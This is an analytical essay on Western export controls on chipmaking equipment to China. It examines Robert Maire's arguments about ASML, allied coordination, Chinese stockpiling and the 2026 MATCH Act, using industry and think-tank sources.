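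Chinese buyers may have made some of those purchases to get ahead of further restrictions. China's share stayed near half until the Netherlands added the 1970i and 1980i to its export controls in September 2024, then fell to 27% the next quarter. The quarterly shares are consistent with buyers getting ahead of that change too, but also with ASML having filled the old orders by then.

In October 2025 the US House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. Daniel Nenni wrote on SemiWiki that the report detailed how China was stockpiling these machines. In a note the same day, Maire complained that Congress had woken up to the problem "long after cows are gone".

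### Did the sanctions backfire?

Maire had made a stronger argument two years earlier, in *The Coming China Chipocalypse* (November 2023). He noted that China accounted for 48% of Lam's business, 46% of ASML's and 43% of KLA's. He concluded that the sanctions had done the opposite of what Washington intended, because they had "scared" China into buying far more equipment than it needed. He expected the industry to suffer when that equipment started producing chips.

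Maire expected the American memory maker Micron and the contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries to suffer most. A fab's machines are a sunk cost, so in a glut a chipmaker can keep selling as long as the price covers materials, labour and power. Maire thought Chinese companies would be more willing than others to do this because they cared about market share, not quarterly profits. He expected the toolmakers to benefit at first but lose out later as China replaced their machines with its own.

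Maire's explanation is plausible, but he overstated the role of fear. He did not mention ASML's unfilled orders, and the shares he quoted were high partly because other customers had cut their spending. The type of machine China bought also matters, because the rules of 2022 and 2023 aimed to limit advanced chips. Large purchases of equipment for mature chips could hurt GlobalFoundries without defeating that aim, but SemiAnalysis pointed out that a fab can move some of its DUV machines from mature chips to advanced ones.

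The longer slump in memory chips that Maire had feared also looked less likely by October 2025, when he wrote on SemiWiki that an AI-driven memory cycle "could be huge".

### The zero-sum argument

The November note is somewhat at odds with what Maire told investors in July 2022. He wrote on SemiWiki that the chip industry was a "zero sum game" and that a ban on sales to China would have little or no long-term effect on ASML, changing only where its machines were shipped.

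He assumed that the world needs a certain quantity of chips, so if China cannot make them, other chipmakers will, and they will need the machines that China could not buy. He also assumed that ASML could sell every machine it made, because customers outside China were already waiting, and that those customers had no other supplier. This last assumption became somewhat less secure in July 2026, when a report of a Chinese-made DUV machine sent ASML's shares down by about 9%.

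Maire continued to use the theory in 2023. In May he applied it to memory chips on SemiWiki, comparing their market to petroleum, and called the China issue "overblown". In July he wrote in the title of his note on ASML's second-quarter results that they "Prove China Concerns Overblown". The results could not prove this, because a strong quarter with unusually high sales to China is little evidence of how ASML would do without them. China's share had just tripled, and ASML (2023) said extra immersion DUV revenue had lifted its profit margin above its forecast.

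In his SemiWiki note of 9 October, Maire no longer expected chipmakers elsewhere in Asia and beyond to replace lost Chinese sales any time soon. In November he wrote that without China "the equipment industry would be cut in half". He still called the industry "somewhat of a zero sum game", but now argued from this that each machine sold to China would reduce the need for chips made elsewhere.

The events of 2023 support half of his original theory. Machines did move easily from one group of customers to another, but they moved towards China because buyers elsewhere were not waiting for them. A complete ban that year would probably have reduced ASML's sales, at least until demand recovered.

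ASML's total sales since then appear to support Maire's view much better. According to *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the company expects total sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, about 36% more than in 2025. This implies sales of just under €33 billion in 2025. ASML (2025) had forecast growth of around 15% for that year, which would put 2024 sales at about €28 billion. Total sales are therefore on course to grow by more than half in two years, while China's share has fallen.

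China's share fell mainly because ASML's sales to everyone else grew so fast, and most of that growth did not come from machines that China gave up. A fifth of €44–45 billion puts sales to China in 2026 at about €9 billion. In 2023, China's share of total sales was slightly below its share of system sales. If the same was true in 2025, and its share of total sales was around 30%, ASML sold China nearly €10 billion of equipment and services in 2025. On this rough estimate, sales to China fell by about €1 billion in 2026, while sales to everyone else grew by more than €12 billion.

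The AI boom explains much of this growth. 金融界 reported from ASML's October investor call that the company expects its EUV sales to rise by more than 45% in 2026. China could not buy those machines before the boom or since. The boom also contradicts Maire's first assumption, that the world's demand for chips was fixed.

ASML's forecast of October 2025 is a fairer test, since the company made it before much of the growth of 2026. ICT Business reported that ASML expected its sales to China to decline significantly in 2026. The company did not expect its total sales to fall, so Maire was right that it could make up for weaker sales to China. He was wrong about how, because customers elsewhere were going to buy different machines from the ones China no longer wanted. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary* (2025) recorded that ASML expected EUV sales to rise and DUV sales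 to fall.

A year later, immersion machines were scarce too. ASML had planned to raise its capacity to make immersion DUV and standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027. By October 2026 it no longer thought this would be enough, and Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reported that it was considering a further expansion. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026) reported that a shortfall was expected in both 2027 and 2028. If a government barred China from buying immersion machines during that shortage, other chipmakers would probably buy many of them instead, much as Maire predicted in 2022.

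## Maire on acting alone or with allies

A ban would cost ASML little if other chipmakers would buy the machines China could not. In notes from 2022 and 2023, Maire argued that the United States should not ask allies to give up sales it would not give up itself. He also thought that a ban by only one of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would mainly help toolmakers in the other two, and that the three together could hold China back for decades.

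### Fairness

In July 2022, Maire accused the US of hypocrisy for wanting an ally to stop selling chipmaking tools to China when China was the largest and fastest-growing market for American toolmakers. He argued that a government should stop its own companies' sales if it wants an ally to do the same. "You should lead by example and halt your tool sales as well," he wrote on SemiWiki. He suspected that politicians preferred to hurt a Dutch company because American ones spend millions on lobbying in Washington.

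The October 2022 rules did much of what Maire wanted. The United States restricted its own companies first, and Japanese toolmakers faced no comparable restrictions for more than nine months. But the rules fell short of the halt he had called for, because American companies could still sell to China's mature fabs.

ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reported the House Select Committee's finding that Chinese buyers had legally bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers, 66% more than in 2022. China provided as much as 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). On these figures, none of the three countries had given up the Chinese market, but the figures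 don't show how much more each would have sold without the rules.

In May 2023 Maire made the same charge against American toolmakers. In *Micron Mandarin Memory Machinations*, Maire (2023) complained that they were asking for money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip production in the United States, while moving business and jobs to Asia, which "smacks of hypocrisy".

American toolmakers had indeed been moving work abroad. For CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen compared the three largest American toolmakers' equipment sales in China with the value of all such equipment exported there from the United States. In 2016 their sales were 1.1 times those exports, so nearly all their machines came from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, so about two-thirds came from factories elsewhere.

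Industry sources told CSIS that much of this shift began as a legal way around controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. In 2020, KLA's chief executive told investors that a new rule would affect the tools KLA made in California. The company also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Maire was right about where the work was going, but US rules had given the companies a reason to move it.

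### Competition

In the same July 2022 note, Maire wrote that banning only ASML would be "pointless" because Nikon and Canon also made DUV machines. In February 2023, he wrote on SemiWiki that with the Dutch and Japanese joining the restrictions, the American companies Applied Materials and Lam no longer had to worry about Tokyo Electron or ASM International "eating their lunch in China".

As an example with hypothetical numbers, suppose a Chinese fab needs ten etching machines for the extra steps in multi-patterning and would normally buy six from Lam and four from Tokyo Electron.

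| Who bans sales | Lam sells | Tokyo Electron sells | Chinese toolmakers sell | The fab gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| United States only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| United States and Japan | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If the United States acts alone, Lam loses six sales, while the fab loses only the time it needs to adapt its process to a different machine. Tokyo Electron gains those sales, the maintenance work, and the experience of solving the fab's problems. Under a joint ban, the fab can buy only what Chinese toolmakers can supply.

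The second row depends on Tokyo Electron having a suitable machine and enough spare capacity. Nikon would have struggled to meet that condition in immersion lithography, where ASML makes about 90 of every 100 machines. If China had been buying 30 of those 90, Nikon would have had to make about four times as many machines to replace them and still supply its other customers. Canon makes no immersion machines. A ban on ASML alone would therefore have hurt Chinese fabs for some time, so "pointless" was too strong. Maire's argument works better for dry scanners and process tools.

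In line with Maire's account, the House committee found that differences between the three countries' rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese companies that US toolmakers could not supply, ARY News reported. Industry sources also told CSIS that Chinese customers were asking suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to remove US citizens from their supply chains.

The companies' total sales show no large loss to foreign competitors. In every year from 2016 to 2024 (the last an estimate), the three American companies' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere. ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing equipment, also did better in China than in the rest of the world. CSIS thought the most likely explanation was that Chinese buyers were stockpiling ahead of further controls. In a market growing that fast, a toolmaker can lose customers to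 a competitor and still report higher sales.

The losses may have become easier to see once Chinese buying slowed. In *AMAT- In line QTR*, Maire (2025) blamed the weak forecast Applied Materials gave in February 2025 on lost market share as well as export rules.

### Effectiveness

In February 2023, Maire argued for a joint ban on the grounds that the US, Japan and the Netherlands made the vast majority of chipmaking equipment, and an even larger share of the most advanced. Without any equipment from the three countries, he wrote, China could not produce "even the most rudimentary semiconductors". He accepted that Chinese companies could copy some deposition and etching tools. But he said they had no suppliers of lenses like those of Zeiss and Nikon, and lacked both the millions of lines of code in a KLA inspection tool and decades of accumulated skill. EUV had taken more than 35 years to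 develop. He expected everyone else to be decades further ahead by the time China had copied the machines of 2023.

Chinese toolmakers were still small in 2023, supplying 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6% of what customers in China bought, according to CSIS. CSIS also cited a Bernstein Research estimate of 15% for the second figure. Almost all of the Chinese machines were for older nodes. Maire was right about how much China depended on foreign suppliers, but McGuire's estimate that a fab with only Chinese tools could make 90nm chips suggests that Maire exaggerated how little China would have left without them.

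There is now more reason to question his forecast that copying would take decades. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. In September 2024, Bernstein thought China might miss its goals for equipment. But in July 2026, the press reported that a Shanghai company planned to build five immersion machines that year and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025, so 20 would be about 15% of that number.

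These are plans. Besides the number of machines, a chipmaker needs to know how accurately a scanner aligns its patterns, how many wafers it processes an hour and how often it breaks down.

If the Shanghai company delivers working machines in those numbers, Maire was wrong to expect that copying them would take decades from 2023. He would look less wrong if the count started in 2006, when China called for self-sufficiency in chip technology in a national plan, around the time ASML was bringing immersion machines to market. China would then have needed about 20 years to reach a technology that was about 20 years old, while ASML had moved on to EUV.

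*China cracking global market for chip making equipment*, by the market research firm Yole Group, questions the common assumption that Western toolmakers lead by 10 to 20 years. It describes Chinese suppliers advancing step by step with "good enough" tools for local fabs. A machine can be good enough for a subsidised Chinese fab long before anyone elsewhere would buy it, and Maire's comparison with the leading edge does not account for this.

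For now, the DUV machines already in China matter more than another 25 Chinese scanners, which would add little. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* estimates that China has several hundred DUV machines and predicts that they will print millions of high-end logic dies, the individual pieces of silicon that go into AI processors, in 2026. Maire was discussing a joint ban on new sales, which would leave those machines running for as long as their owners could maintain them.

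### How Washington seeks alignment

Washington persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their 2023 rules, but it has also acted without its allies' agreement. The Netherlands began requiring export licenses for older immersion machines only after the United States had restricted them itself. Van Gerven took this as a sign that Washington would act when diplomacy failed.

Washington's strongest instrument for this is the foreign direct product rule. Ordinary export controls cover goods leaving the United States and foreign goods with enough American content. This rule can also cover a foreign machine if American technology or software was used to make it or certain components inside it. A scanner contains many chips, and almost every chip factory uses American tools, so a broadly written rule could require an American licence for nearly any scanner, even one with no American-made parts.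 Such a rule would give Washington a public veto over ASML. Maire had suspected in 2022 that it already held a private one from the Cymer sale.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Washington was considering using the rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron. In *The China Syndrome*, Maire (2024) called the possible restrictions "draconian". When the Commerce Department extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools that December, it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries. Dutch and Japanese companies continued to answer mainly to their own governments, which knew that Washington could withdraw the exemption.

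For more than a year after that, the US government did not substantively update its chip controls, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The Trump administration was reluctant to tighten them and considered loosening some, so members of Congress began writing their own.

On 2 April 2026 a bipartisan group introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in both chambers of Congress. The findings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) state that adversaries are "exploiting gaps in the current export control regime". The companies listed in the findings include SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and toolmakers such as AMEC and NAURA.

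Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill as banning DUV exports to all of China and further restricting five named Chinese companies. The original version also banned servicing at advanced fabs and covered cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Fabs in China under American or allied control could keep buying, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS (2026)).

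The bill would give allies 150 days to match the American restrictions. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026 and the period began that day, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have until 19 May 2027.

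As of 5 December 2026, the bill is close to becoming law. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to put it and two other export-control bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include them. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Dutch news agency ANP expected a vote in mid-December. It saw almost no chance of the bill failing while it remained part of the defence package, according to *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (Dagblad010, 2026).

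Negotiators have softened one important part of the text. The earlier version banned servicing restricted machines in China outright, but Faisal reported that ASML and other companies would now be able to do it with American permission. The effect of this change depends on how often officials grant permission.

Maire is not known to have commented on the bill. In October 2025, six months before its introduction, he complained in his note on the SEMICON West trade show that Congress had taken notice too late. His earlier arguments favour joint controls that cover more than lithography, but do not settle whether the United States should impose them on allies that refuse.

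### The case for the bill and the objections to it

Supporters argue that restrictions on particular Chinese companies are too easy to evade. A restricted chipmaker can buy through a front company or move a fab into a new subsidiary, and the seller may not know who will use the machine. Sellers wouldn't need to know if the restrictions covered the whole country, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* points out. AEI wants officials to deny export licenses by default for sales anywhere in China, and to define restricted machines by their technical performance.

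The foundation also defends the deadline. The Dutch government has little reason to give up ASML's sales if it believes a president might drop the threat of American controls. A legal obligation on the Commerce Department makes the threat more credible, and the 150 days leave time to negotiate a settlement. But American diplomats would have less freedom to offer the Dutch a deal short of full alignment.

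Some members of Congress also wanted diplomacy. In April John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to press the Dutch government. He cited reports that ASML planned to begin shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of 2026, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026).

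The Dutch government mainly objects to another country setting its export rules. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that each country should set its own and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reported. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, two days after the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The quotations from Jetten and Šefčovič appear in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a Chinese state outlet's attack on the bill.

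This differs from the unfairness Maire described in 2022. The United States now restricts its own companies more tightly than the Dutch and Japanese governments do theirs, so it can say it has led by example. The Dutch complaint would still apply even if every country's companies lost the same share of their sales.

Jetten also says that existing agreements are enough to deal with concerns about exports of advanced technology. That claim is harder to defend for servicing, which the Netherlands still largely allows. Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* says the Biden administration pressed its allies on servicing but did not get them to align fully. It also says that restricting maintenance could gradually degrade the machines China already has.

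With the vote approaching, members of the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Jetten then announced his own direct appeal to Washington, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

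ASML, which has sales in China to protect, has warned that tighter restrictions would push China to create competing machines. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said so in May, according to Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026). Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, repeated the point in October.

The evidence from CSIS supports only part of their argument. Fear of controls clearly made Chinese companies want local suppliers. In 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it, the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to replace American equipment, with more than 800 people working on it full time. But China set targets for domestic tools before the controls, and its toolmakers' research spending was already growing very fast. That growth has slowed somewhat since 2021, perhaps because the newer rules also cut the toolmakers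 off from American parts and expertise.

CSIS offered this as one plausible reading and acknowledged that stockpiling of foreign machines could also explain the slowdown. Its figures leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries and Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment, China's main scanner maker, because those companies do not publish the data. The figures are therefore weakest on lithography, the field Fouquet and Dassen were discussing.

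The bill could also raise the price of memory chips. CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that abruptly ending deliveries or servicing would reduce the two companies' output during a worldwide shortage. American data centre operators and electronics companies would then pay more. In 2023 Maire worried about the opposite, that a flood of Chinese memory chips would ruin Micron's prices.
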